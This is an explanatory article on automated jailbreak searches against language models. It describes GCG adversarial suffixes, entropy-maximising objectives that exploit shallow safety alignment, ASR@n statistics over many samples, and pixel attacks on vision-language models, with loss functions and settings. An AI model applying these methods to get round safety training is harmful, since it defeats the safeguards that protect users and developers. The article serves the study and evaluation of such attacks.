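# Entropy and diversity objectives in adversarial search against language models

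## What does an adversarial search against a language model look for?

An adversarial search against a language model is an automated search for inputs that make the model misbehave, for instance by answering a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Security researchers and AI developers run these searches to find weaknesses before others do. Most searches maximise only the chance that an attack works. A smaller group instead maximises the entropy of the model's output (roughly, how unpredictable it is) or the variety of the attacks found. Neither entropy nor variety measures harm, so it is not obvious why maximising them should uncover any. The explanation depends on how a language model produces text and how evaluators count successes.

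### From probabilities to an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Append one token, run the model again, and the result is the distribution for the following position. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt q is therefore a product:

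P(y | q) = P(y₁ | q) × P(y₂ | q, y₁) × P(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) × …

A decoding rule then picks the tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time, apart from numerical noise in the hardware. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. The software usually divides the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities. Temperatures below 1 widen the gap in probability between likely and unlikely tokens, and temperatures above 1 narrow it.

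Safety training adjusts the same probabilities until a refusal is by far the most likely answer to a harmful request. Harmful answers become rare but remain possible, and their probability may be one in a hundred or one in a billion. An evaluator who reads a single answer cannot tell these cases apart and misses tail behaviour, which means answers that seldom appear in one sample but are likely to appear over many.

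Sampling one answer instead of decoding greedily does not by itself make a model easier to attack. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time with a single greedy answer and 14.1% with a single sampled one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sampling helps the attacker from the second try onward, because it can give a new answer where greedy decoding would repeat the first.

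### The loop

Nearly every automated attack repeats a loop in which it proposes inputs, scores them, keeps the best, and uses what it has learned to propose new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran versions of this loop against 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates had been near zero in most of the defences' original evaluations. The versions differ mainly in how they propose inputs, which determines how much access the attacker needs to the target model (the model under attack). With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. With weaker access, the attacker sees only the probabilities of output tokens, or only the finished text.

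*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request intact, appends a short string of tokens called the suffix, and improves the suffix one token at a time. Because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens are most likely to improve the score at each position. It then picks a random batch of these single-token swaps, runs the model on each to get its exact score, adopts the best, and repeats. With the default settings that Nasr and colleagues cite, GCG runs 500 rounds of 512 evaluations for a 20-token suffix.

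In 2023, the gradient attack GCG made the open model Vicuna produce an exact target string in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for the best earlier method. In October 2025, however, Nasr and colleagues called gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They recommended searching in the text itself.

Some models accept images as well as text, and images are easier to search. A pixel's brightness can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient directly without swapping tokens. This also requires white-box access. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes such attacks as typically very successful and notes that researchers use them to estimate a system's worst-case vulnerability.

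An attacker without access to the target model's gradients can have another language model write the attacks. Reinforcement learning trains this attacker model by raising the probability of attacks that earned a reward. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker model writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, and the only reward is a classifier's judgement of whether each answer is a success or a failure. Such a reward doesn't encourage novelty, so the attacker model can narrow onto a few near-identical attacks, which researchers call mode collapse.

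Evolutionary search involves no training. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests its defence against a loop in which one model proposes variants, another grades each response from 0 to 10, and a store keeps a varied population of surviving variants. The attacker observes what the target does and whether the attack met its goal, but not the target's internals.

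### What the score rewards

Ideally, the score would be the total probability of all harmful answers to the request. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) writes this as a sum and points out that there are far too many harmful answers to list. Researchers therefore mostly use one of two substitutes. Both are success-only objectives, meaning that they reward only whether an attack works or how likely it is to work.

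GCG uses the affirmative objective. The attacker fixes a compliant opening phrase, usually "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and minimises

loss = −log P(opening phrase | prompt).

The attacker hopes that a model that has begun to comply will continue. Zou and colleagues targeted a whole phrase rather than one complete harmful answer because many other answers would be equally good. They didn't target the word "Sure" alone because a suffix can also make it likely by changing the subject to something innocent. The objective also takes little compute, since the attacker can calculate it without generating or grading any answers.

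The alternative is to let the target model answer and have a judge score the result. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about thirty stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", a rule it took from Zou and colleagues. Under that rule, a page of gibberish counts as a success. Today the judge is more often a language model that returns a harm score between 0 and 1, with a cutoff for success, which Beyer and colleagues set at 0.5.

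Many searches use a judge only at the end, to count successes. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) uses the judge during the search, maximising its average score over the answers that the target model might give. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities of harm, that average equals the probability of a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one step of this method takes as much computation as sampling 392 answers of 256 tokens, compared with 92 for ordinary GCG.

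The affirmative objective has a known bias. Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on four models from 2023 and 2024 and labelled the answers by hand. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Attacks that drove the loss lower produced fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and off-topic answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. To check whether GCG was simply optimising poorly, they wrote the target phrase into the model's answer themselves, which amounts to perfect optimisation. Success hardly improved, so the objective was at least partly at fault.

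The phrase also fit the models poorly. Llama 3 tends to open with "Here" rather than "Sure", and changing only the target phrase to match made the loss easier to lower and the attacks more successful. Openings chosen for each model raised GCG's success on Llama 3 from about 15% to 70% or more. Beyer and colleagues report the same problem for many more recent models. Geisler and colleagues also worry that developers will probably defend against this objective first, since everybody uses it, and that a low success rate may then show only that they have done so.

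Using a judge's score avoids the fixed phrase but introduces other errors. Zhu and colleagues found that existing judges gave success rates of up to nearly 40% on Gemma 2, where human labelling gave 10%. Beyer and colleagues had people re-grade 400 answers that their judge had marked harmful. The judge was right on 59% of the greedy answers and 54% of the harder cases, in which it had marked only one of many sampled answers harmful. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) also re-judged identical outputs in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies, and found that the measured success rate changed with the description of the forbidden behaviour given to the judge. A search that optimises a judge's score will presumably exploit some of these errors.

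### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is 0. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, and a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely tokens gives 11.5, the most that a vocabulary of that size allows. A model that is about to refuse sits near the bottom of this range. Suppose it puts 98% on one opening word and shares the other 2% equally among a hundred alternatives: the entropy is then about 0.19.

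An entropy objective selects the input that produces high entropy at one or more token positions in the answer. Beyer and colleagues use the first token. The calculation needs no target phrase or judge, so the objective is data-free, or label-free. It also doesn't take content into account. Ten equally likely ways of saying no have an entropy of 2.3 nats, even though all of them are harmless.

### Counting successes over many tries

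If a model rarely gives harmful answers, the number of tries matters as much as the attack. The usual measure is ASR@n (attack success rate at n), the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates at least one of n sampled answers harmful.

For a single prompt the arithmetic is short. Let each sampled answer be harmful with probability p, independently of the others. All n answers are harmless with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

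1 − (1−p)ⁿ.

If each independent sample has probability p = 0.01 of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful sample is about 39% in 50 samples and about 95% in 300.

Across a whole set of requests the curve is flatter, because requests differ in difficulty. If a hundred requests all have p = 0.01, ASR@1 is 1% and ASR@50 is about 39%. If instead ten have p = 0.1 and ninety have p = 0, ASR@1 is still 1%, but ASR@50 is just under 10%, and more sampling cannot raise it above 10%. Real test sets fall somewhere between these cases. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, re-analysed jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. They found the expected exponential improvement on each prompt, but for most models the average over prompts improved only as a power of n. They prove that this happens when enough prompts have success probabilities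 close to zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception, which fits this explanation because every prompt was jailbroken within the sampling budget, so no very hard prompts were left to slow the average's improvement.

Depending on the shape of this spread, an attack that does worse on one try can do better over many. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model the success probabilities across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The share of requests still unbroken after n tries then shrinks roughly as n^(−α). A small α means that many requests have a success probability near zero, so the share shrinks slowly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random alterations of the text did worse than the ADV-LLM attack on one try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Using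 the Beta distribution and 100 samples per request, Feng and colleagues predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with twelve for the baseline method.

The formula assumes that the n tries really differ, and this assumption can fail without anyone noticing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack with one fixed prompt per request against a target running at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Its hundred attempts differed only through noise in how the server grouped its work. The suggested check is to divide the number of distinct responses by n.

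Some evaluations, such as the one in *The Great Pretender* (2026), are stricter and count an attack only if all n attempts succeed, which for one prompt has probability pⁿ. A prompt that works nine times in ten is almost certain to succeed at least once in 50 tries, but has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding every time. The stricter rule suits someone who wants to know whether an attack is dependable. ASR@n is the better guide for a developer whose model answers the same kind of request thousands of times a day, because a single harmful answer is already a failure.

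### What a search can spread out

ASR@n does not specify what varies between the n tries. Beyer and colleagues sample many answers to one attack prompt, while Feng and colleagues also allow a new attack prompt for each try. Methods that pursue entropy or diversity differ in a similar way, and they can spread out any of three things.

The search looks for an input that flattens the target model's next-token distribution at one or more positions. The attacker needs access to the model's token probabilities, but can then calculate the entropy exactly without generating a full answer.

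A search can target the set of answers a model gives, aiming for repeated samples that differ from one another. The entropy over whole answers equals the sum, over positions, of the expected next-token entropies. But this entropy treats each wording as a separate answer, so ten paraphrases of the same refusal count as ten answers. A search for different kinds of behaviour has to sample answers and compare their meanings.

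Some searches look for a set of attack prompts that differ from each other, as the evolutionary search does by storing varied prompts that survive selection. The search needs access to the target model to find out which prompts work, but not to compare them.

Spread in one of these places does not guarantee spread in another. A single suffix may flatten the distribution over the first token and yield fifty different answers, but it is still one attack, which a developer could perhaps block with one filter. A hundred differently worded prompts may all draw the same refusal. A target model may also have ten likely ways to begin its response and still refuse after each one. Papers use the word "diversity" for all of this, so a claim that a search found more diversity is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers compared.

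## Why would making the start of an answer less predictable produce harmful answers?

The simplest entropy search flattens only the probability distribution over the answer's first token. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) present it as a proof of concept in *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, another version of their paper on sampling. Entropy doesn't depend on content, so the search can find harmful answers only if it raises the probability of openings that lead to them. Research on safety training gives a reason to expect that it does.

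### Safety training mostly changes the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested two chat models on 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To see where safety training had changed the models, they took harmful answers to the same requests and compared each chat model's next-token distribution at each position with that of its base model, the version before safety training. They measured the difference by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

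Two further experiments support this. Qi and colleagues forced the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the chat model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens 57.0% of the time. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

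This shallowness seems to come from how models are trained. People who write example refusals refuse straight away, so the training data lacks answers that begin to help and then stop. Reinforcement learning leaves the same gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning and so isn't penalised for what would follow one. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that training usually penalises large departures from the original model, which favours changing only a few early tokens. The problem extends beyond the models of 2023 and 2024, as *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models.

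The weakness is easy to see if one splits the probability of a harmful answer into its first token h₁ and the rest:

P(answer | q) = P(h₁ | q) × P(rest | q, h₁).

Qi and colleagues point out that training can push the first factor to almost 0 and leave the second near 1. The product is tiny, so the model looks safe, but an attacker only needs to raise the first factor because the second is already high.

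The first word doesn't always predict what follows, though. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as a stand-in for refusal when explaining why jailbreaks (prompts that get round a refusal) succeed. In about 10% of its cases, the model's first word was the same for the original prompt, which failed, as for the jailbreak, which succeeded. An attack aimed only at the first token presumably misses whatever made the jailbreak succeed in those cases.

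Making the start of an answer less predictable could steer a model away from refusing, because refusals are so uniform. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports that refusals start with low entropy and keep it, whereas unsafe answers have higher and more variable entropy. *Furina* (2026) reports that several families of attack with quite different methods all raise output entropy. This correlation can't show that raising entropy causes harmful answers, but an entropy search tests that directly.

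### The loss

Beyer and colleagues minimise

loss(q) = −H(P(y₁ | q, y₁ ∈ S)).

Here q is the whole prompt (including the part the search can change), y₁ is the first token of the answer, S is a set of allowed first tokens, and H is entropy. GCG minimizes a loss, so the minus sign makes it search for high entropy.

The condition y₁ ∈ S means that the attacker discards the probability of every token outside S and rescales the rest to sum to 1. This removes control tokens, which mark the structure of a conversation and carry no content. Beyer and colleagues give the end-of-text token as an example. Without the restriction, a search could increase entropy by making the target model more likely to stop before writing anything, which would leave the attacker with a useless empty answer.

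Rescaling the probabilities over only the allowed tokens can give a suffix high entropy even when most sampled answers are empty. Suppose a suffix gives the end-of-text token a probability of 90% and ten ordinary words 1% each. The entropy is 0.56 nats over all eleven tokens, but 2.30 nats over the ten allowed words, the highest possible for ten outcomes. Nine in ten sampled answers would still be empty. So the restriction only makes sense if the attacker also bans the excluded tokens while sampling, or if the target model rarely picks them.

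The entropy is calculated from the model's raw scores at the last input position, as in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which measures it for a different purpose. GCG can use the entropy's gradient to propose token swaps, and the rest of GCG's loop stays the same.

The gradient also gives a clue to which openings the objective favours. If zᵢ is the raw score of token i and pᵢ its probability, then

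∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ (log pᵢ + H).

For a dominant refusal this is negative, and for its rivals it is positive, so entropy rises as the refusal loses probability. Because of the factor pᵢ, the entropy objective pushes hardest on rivals that are already fairly likely. If the refusal has about 98% of the probability, an opening at 1% gets roughly fifty times the push of an opening at 0.01%. The affirmative objective, by contrast, pushes one fixed phrase however unlikely it is. A suffix can't move each score separately, so the formula describes only a tendency towards openings that the target model might well have used without an attack.

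### A toy case

Suppose the target model has three possible openings, one of which is a refusal. Without an attack, the refusal has probability 0.98 and the other two have 0.01 each, which gives an entropy of 0.11 nats. A suffix changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which raises the entropy to 0.95 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three outcomes.

Suppose also that a tenth of the answers with a non-refusal opening turn out harmful, and that answers with a refusal opening never do. The chance p that a sampled answer is harmful is then

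p = P(non-refusal opening) × P(harmful | non-refusal opening).

The chance that a single sample is harmful rises from 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 to 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Over 50 samples, the chance of at least one harmful answer rises from about 10% to 87%. A refusal is still the most likely opening, so greedy decoding produces a refusal in both cases, and an evaluator who reads only the greedy answer sees no change.

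Almost everything here hangs on the one-tenth. Shallow alignment is the reason to expect something above zero, but nothing in the loss checks it.

The toy case also suggests why the objective might do badly on single answers. Entropy over three openings is highest when all are equally likely, so the objective doesn't reward pushing the refusal's probability below a third. A suffix that gives the refusal 0.2, one of the other openings 0.79 and the last one 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.55, but its p is 0.08, twice as high as before. The entropy objective ranks this suffix lower even though it is the better attack. With a real vocabulary, making all openings equally likely would leave the refusal with a tiny probability, but a short suffix probably can't flatten the distribution that far.

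### The objective against real models

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with the entropy objective and with the affirmative objective on the first 100 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The judge was StrongREJECT, a fine-tuned language model. They tested four open models, all small by the standards of 2026. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B have ordinary safety training. Llama 3 8B CB adds Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when harmful content begins to form. Llama 2 7B DA is the "deeply aligned" model that Qi and colleagues trained to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning.

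| Model | GCG steps | ASR@1, affirmative | ASR@1, entropy | ASR@50, affirmative | ASR@50, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 250 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 250 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B CB | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B CB | 250 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
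| Llama 2 7B DA | 5 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 7B DA | 250 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

After five steps, the entropy objective is ahead on both ordinary models at 50 samples, by 18 points on Llama 3.1 8B. By 250 steps, the affirmative objective has caught up, and on Gemma 3 it is ahead. Beyer and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid that starts with entropy and switches to the affirmative objective later, though this is only a suggestion so far. The second stage would need a target phrase, so the hybrid would not be data-free, and a suffix that spreads out the openings may not be a good starting point for making one of them likely.

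Gemma 3 comes closest to the toy case. Between step 5 and step 250, the entropy objective's ASR@50 rose from 0.56 to 0.79 while its ASR@1 fell from 0.11 to 0.06, so tracking only single answers would have missed the improvement.

On Llama 3.1 8B after 250 steps, the entropy objective does worse than the affirmative objective with one sample per request but better with fifty. This reversal must come from differences between requests, because for any single request, the prompt more likely to succeed in one try is also more likely to succeed in fifty. The affirmative objective may give some requests a high p (the chance that a sampled answer is harmful) and leave others near zero, while the entropy objective gives a modest p to more of them. That fits the table. Spread helps a given request only by raising p, so the case for entropy is narrower than "spread produces harm" suggests.

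### How firm are the differences?

A hundred requests is a small sample. Elsewhere in the paper, Beyer and colleagues use a two-tailed z-test to compare greedy with sampled answers. By the same test, the table shows no significant difference between the two objectives at 250 steps and 50 samples on any of the four models. The lowest p-value is 0.13, for Gemma 3, where the affirmative objective leads by 8 points.

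Two of the gaps on the ordinary models do look real. The entropy objective leads on Llama 3.1 8B after five steps at 50 samples (p-value about 0.01), and the affirmative objective leads on Gemma 3 after 250 steps with a single answer (p-value about 0.003). Even these results need some caution, because the table allows sixteen comparisons between the objectives, and nearly one of them would fall below 0.05 by chance alone. However, the test treats the two groups of requests as independent, even though both objectives attacked the same hundred requests. A request-by-request comparison could detect smaller differences.

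The entropy objective is probably faster at the start, at least on Llama 3.1 8B, and the claim that it performs comparably at the end is reasonable if "comparably" is read loosely. The Gemma 3 figures are consistent with the entropy objective being anywhere from 18 points worse to 2 points better. Detecting a true gap of 5 points at success rates around 80% would take about 950 requests per objective. The paper's supplement includes code, but in August 2026 the project page at the Technical University of Munich still listed the public code as "Published soon".

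### Why not just raise the temperature?

An attacker can flatten the distribution more easily by sampling at a higher temperature, which needs no gradients or suffix, but temperature affects every token of the answer. In the toy case, lowering the probability of refusal from 0.98 to 0.6 this way would take a temperature of about 4.2. Beyer and colleagues tried temperatures up to 2.0 on Llama 3.1 8B, without any attack, and found that answers quickly became incoherent at the higher settings. Values near 1.0 seemed to work best. With a suffix, the attacker can flatten the distribution at the first position and sample the rest of the answer at an ordinary temperature.

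Temperature still matters after a suffix is added. Beyer and colleagues drew most of their samples at 0.7, which sharpens the distribution again. In the toy case, this changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to roughly 0.71, 0.15 and 0.15, and the chance of at least one success in 50 samples drops from 87% to about 78%.

Moderate temperatures also provide a useful baseline. The following figures are for the plain harmful requests with no suffix.

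| Model | Temperature | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B CB | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B CB | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B DA | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 7B DA | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Going from 0.7 to 1.0 helps most on Llama 3.1 8B, where it adds 12 points at 100 samples and 10 at 1,000. It has almost no effect on the deeply aligned Llama 2.

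The five-step result looks less impressive beside the baseline of sampling with no attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, five steps of the affirmative objective followed by 50 samples reached 46%, about the same as 100 samples with no attack (44% at temperature 0.7). The entropy objective's 64% is clearly higher. But each GCG step takes as much compute as 92 samples, so five steps and 50 samples take about as much as 510 samples. Plain sampling at temperature 1.0 reaches 56% after 100 samples and 71% after 1,000, so with equal compute it would probably reach about 64% too. An attacker with white-box access can sample freely from a private copy, and so gains little from those first five steps. The entropy objective is faster than the affirmative objective, but perhaps not faster than sampling without optimisation.

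### What the answers sound like

Beyer and colleagues also report that the entropy objective produces more natural answers. The target model tends to recite the target phrase word for word under the affirmative objective, whereas under the entropy objective it tends to write in the style it uses for harmless requests. For example, when asked for a violent piece of descriptive writing, Gemma 3 opened with weather and scenery, much as it did for a harmless request of the same form.

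To measure this, they took the first word of each harmful answer and used a symmetric version of KL divergence to compare each objective's distribution of first words with that of the unattacked model on benign requests. The entropy objective's distribution was closer, as expected, since its gradient favours openings that already have some probability. However, the measurement covers only the first word, which is where the affirmative objective imposes its phrase, so it is little evidence of how natural the rest of the answer is.

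A fixed target phrase can also be wrong. One HarmBench request asks for a romance scam script, but its target phrase mentions a technical support scam. Llama 3.1 8B followed this mistake under the affirmative objective but wrote about a romance scam under the entropy objective. A judge might mark both answers harmful, although only the second does what the request asked.

Natural openings do not guarantee harmful content. On Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy objective ended with relatively more answers that scored between 0.2 and 0.4. Beyer and colleagues found that answers around this range mostly comply but are incomplete or off the point. The affirmative objective ended with more of its answers towards the harmful end of the scale.

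### The deeply aligned Llama 2

Beyer and colleagues call the 55% on the deeply aligned Llama 2 surprising. Qi and colleagues had built this model to remove the weakness that makes openings matter. They collected 256 harmful requests and generated a harmful answer to each with a copy of Llama 2 whose safety training they had undone. They then trained the original model on refusals, half of which came straight away and half after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so that the model learned to break off and refuse. Afterwards, writing five tokens of a harmful answer into the model's reply led to a harmful answer 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and writing forty tokens did so 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%.

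Beyer and colleagues conjecture that this training taught the model to recover only from the kind of harmful beginnings that a single fine-tuned model produced, and that the entropy objective leads the model to produce a wider range of them.

If that were the main explanation, the affirmative objective ought to do much worse, because it aims at one stereotyped compliant opening. It reached 52%, which with 100 requests is indistinguishable from 55%. Nor was the weakness entirely new. Qi and colleagues themselves reported in 2024 that GCG with the affirmative objective still succeeded on 18.4% of one set of requests and 19.0% of another. (They used a different judge and averaged the best three of ten runs, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.)

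Much of the apparent effect comes from drawing many samples per request. After 250 optimisation steps, a single answer from the model was harmful for 4% of requests with the affirmative objective and 1% with the entropy objective. With 50 samples per request, the share with at least one harmful answer rose to 52% and 55%. If samples are independent, an average probability of a harmful answer of about 1.6% per sample would be enough to reach 55%, and an evaluator who reads one answer for each of a hundred requests could easily see one harmful answer or none. But sampling alone is not enough. Without a suffix, even 1,000 samples per request produced a harmful answer for only 9% of requests, and after five steps of either objective, 50 samples did so for no more than 5%. The attack needs both a long optimisation and many samples, and the choice between the two objectives seems to matter little.

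There are other reasons to doubt the conjecture. Qi and colleagues trained the model on harmful beginnings from a version of Llama 2 and tested it on ones from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its ability to recover had already carried over to at least one new source. The one answer from this model that Beyer and colleagues print for the entropy objective also includes an ordinary opening, "Of course, I'm happy to help", though one example proves little.

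Part of the explanation may be the suffix's effect on the rest of the answer. On the other three models, ordinary GCG mainly reduced refusals, and the share of non-refusals that were harmful stayed nearly constant. On the deeply aligned Llama 2, that share changed too. The suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes the whole answer, so it can affect later tokens as well as the first ones. A model trained against harmful continuations may be breakable only by a suffix that affects both. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that shallow alignment is one symptom of a model's tendency to continue consistently with the text so far, and that this tendency creates weaknesses beyond the opening words.

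The defence was also modest. Qi and colleagues had no access to Llama 2's original training data, so they fine-tuned a finished model on a few hundred examples, an approach they describe as "inherently sub-optimal". A more thorough version might hold up better against both objectives.

Researchers could test this conjecture fairly easily by collecting harmful answers that the entropy objective elicits from this model, adding them to the recovery training, and running both attacks again. If the entropy objective's ASR@50 fell sharply and the affirmative objective's did not, the missing variety in the training examples would be a much more plausible explanation.

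## What happens when entropy is raised across the whole answer?

Beyer and colleagues extended their objective, which flattens the distribution over the first token, to later tokens. They found no improvement, and the answers sometimes became incoherent. They report this in a single sentence without figures, but there are good reasons to expect it, and later work on models that accept images suggests a way to avoid the problem.

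### Why later positions are different

Many tokens can start a sensible answer, but a few words in, most positions have only one or two sensible continuations, such as the second half of a long word. Raising entropy there mostly moves probability from the right token to wrong ones.

Small error rates at each token compound over a long answer. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the model normally picks a wrong token 0.1% of the time at each position. About 90% of answers then contain no error. If an attack raises the error rate to 5% at the first position only, that share falls to 86%. It falls to 33% if the attack does this at twenty positions, and to 0.6% at all hundred. An error rate of 5% doesn't require much entropy. A position with 95% of the probability on the right token and the rest spread evenly over a hundred wrong ones has an entropy of 0.43 nats.

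This calculation is optimistic because it treats errors as independent. After one wrong token, the model is continuing a text that already contains a mistake, which makes further mistakes more likely.

Later positions also create a problem for the search. The entropy of the first token depends only on the prompt, but the entropy of the sixth also depends on the five tokens before it, so the attacker has to supply text for those five. The obvious choice is the model's current answer, which is usually a refusal when the request is harmful. Flattening the distribution over the sixth token may then just produce more ways of finishing the refusal.

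One response is to raise entropy only where several continuations are already fairly likely. *Few Tokens Matter* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier evidence that a minority of high-entropy tokens, including words such as "however", determine the direction of a chain of reasoning. The other tokens mostly continue in that direction. Raising entropy only at the high-entropy tokens should therefore change the direction of a text with less damage to its grammar than raising it throughout.

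### Images, and three things called success

He and colleagues tested this on vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and produce text. The search changes the picture's pixels, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, PGD uses the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that improves the objective, then pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value. A common limit is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

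Papers on these attacks use "success" for three different outcomes:

- **A wrong answer.** The model describes a street as a football match. This is a failure of reliability, and the description may be harmless.
- **An unsafe caption of a harmless picture.** The user asks for a description of an ordinary photograph, and the model describes violence or sexual content that isn't there. Nobody asked for anything harmful.
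- **Compliance with a harmful request.** The user asks for something the model should refuse, and the model provides it. This is what the text attacks on HarmBench measure.

The first of these is much the easiest to cause, and a high rate of wrong answers says little about the other two.

The earlier approach to entropy in this setting was MIE (maximising information entropy), which Liu, Wang and colleagues published in 2024. MIE is designed to make the model give wrong answers. It raises entropy at every step of the caption, without prioritising any step, in the output probabilities, the attention weights (which control how much each token draws on the others) and the internal activations.

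### Raising entropy at a fifth of the positions

*High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points* (He et al., revised May 2026) reports attacks on three open models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL3.5 4B and LLaVA-1.5 7B. The attacks used 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and a pixel limit of 8/255.

1. The model captions the original photograph with greedy decoding.
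2. The attacker feeds that caption back in, calculates the entropy Hₜ at every position t, and selects the fifth of positions where it is highest. In a caption of 60 tokens, that is 12 positions.
3. The search adjusts the pixels over 300 steps to maximise the average entropy over the selected set S:

   L = (1/|S|) × Σ Hₜ, for t in S.

4. Every 50 steps, the attacker takes a new caption of the altered picture and selects the positions again.

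Step 4 deals with choosing the preceding text. When He and colleagues left it out, the share of unsafe captions fell from 34.6% to 22.6%, presumably because the model was writing a different caption from the one the search was working on. Updating the text at every step raised the share only to 35.1% and took 1,657 seconds instead of 285.

The main version, EGA, adds a token bank, which lists the 100 tokens that the basic attack most often replaced on a source model. EGA attacks the most uncertain fifth of positions, plus any other position where the original caption has a token from the bank.

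The table compares selected positions with all positions for EGA and MIE. It reports damage as the drop in CIDEr, a score of how closely a caption's wording matches reference captions.

| Model | Attack | CIDEr drop, selected | CIDEr drop, all | Unsafe captions, selected | Unsafe captions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | EGA | 0.883 | 0.894 | 34.9% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MIE | 0.885 | 0.892 | 34.6% | 11.4% |
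| InternVL3.5 4B | EGA | 0.862 | 0.885 | 30.2% | 25.3% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | MIE | 0.903 | 0.905 | 23.8% | 18.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | EGA | 0.846 | 0.853 | 38.6% | 34.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | MIE | 0.891 | 0.893 | 44.3% | 17.2% |

In all six rows, attacking every position damages the caption only very slightly more than attacking the selected positions, so the selected positions account for nearly all the damage. Attacking every position also produces fewer unsafe captions, by about 5 points for EGA and between 5 and 27 points for MIE, possibly because it produces more garbled text, which a judge would mark as wrong but not as unsafe.

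He et al. also varied the share of positions attacked from a fifth to all of them and reported a U-shaped curve. Caption damage was greatest at about 20%, weaker in the middle, and rose partway back between 80% and 100%. Their table does not fully support this claim, because it shows slightly more damage from attacking all positions than from attacking only the selected ones.

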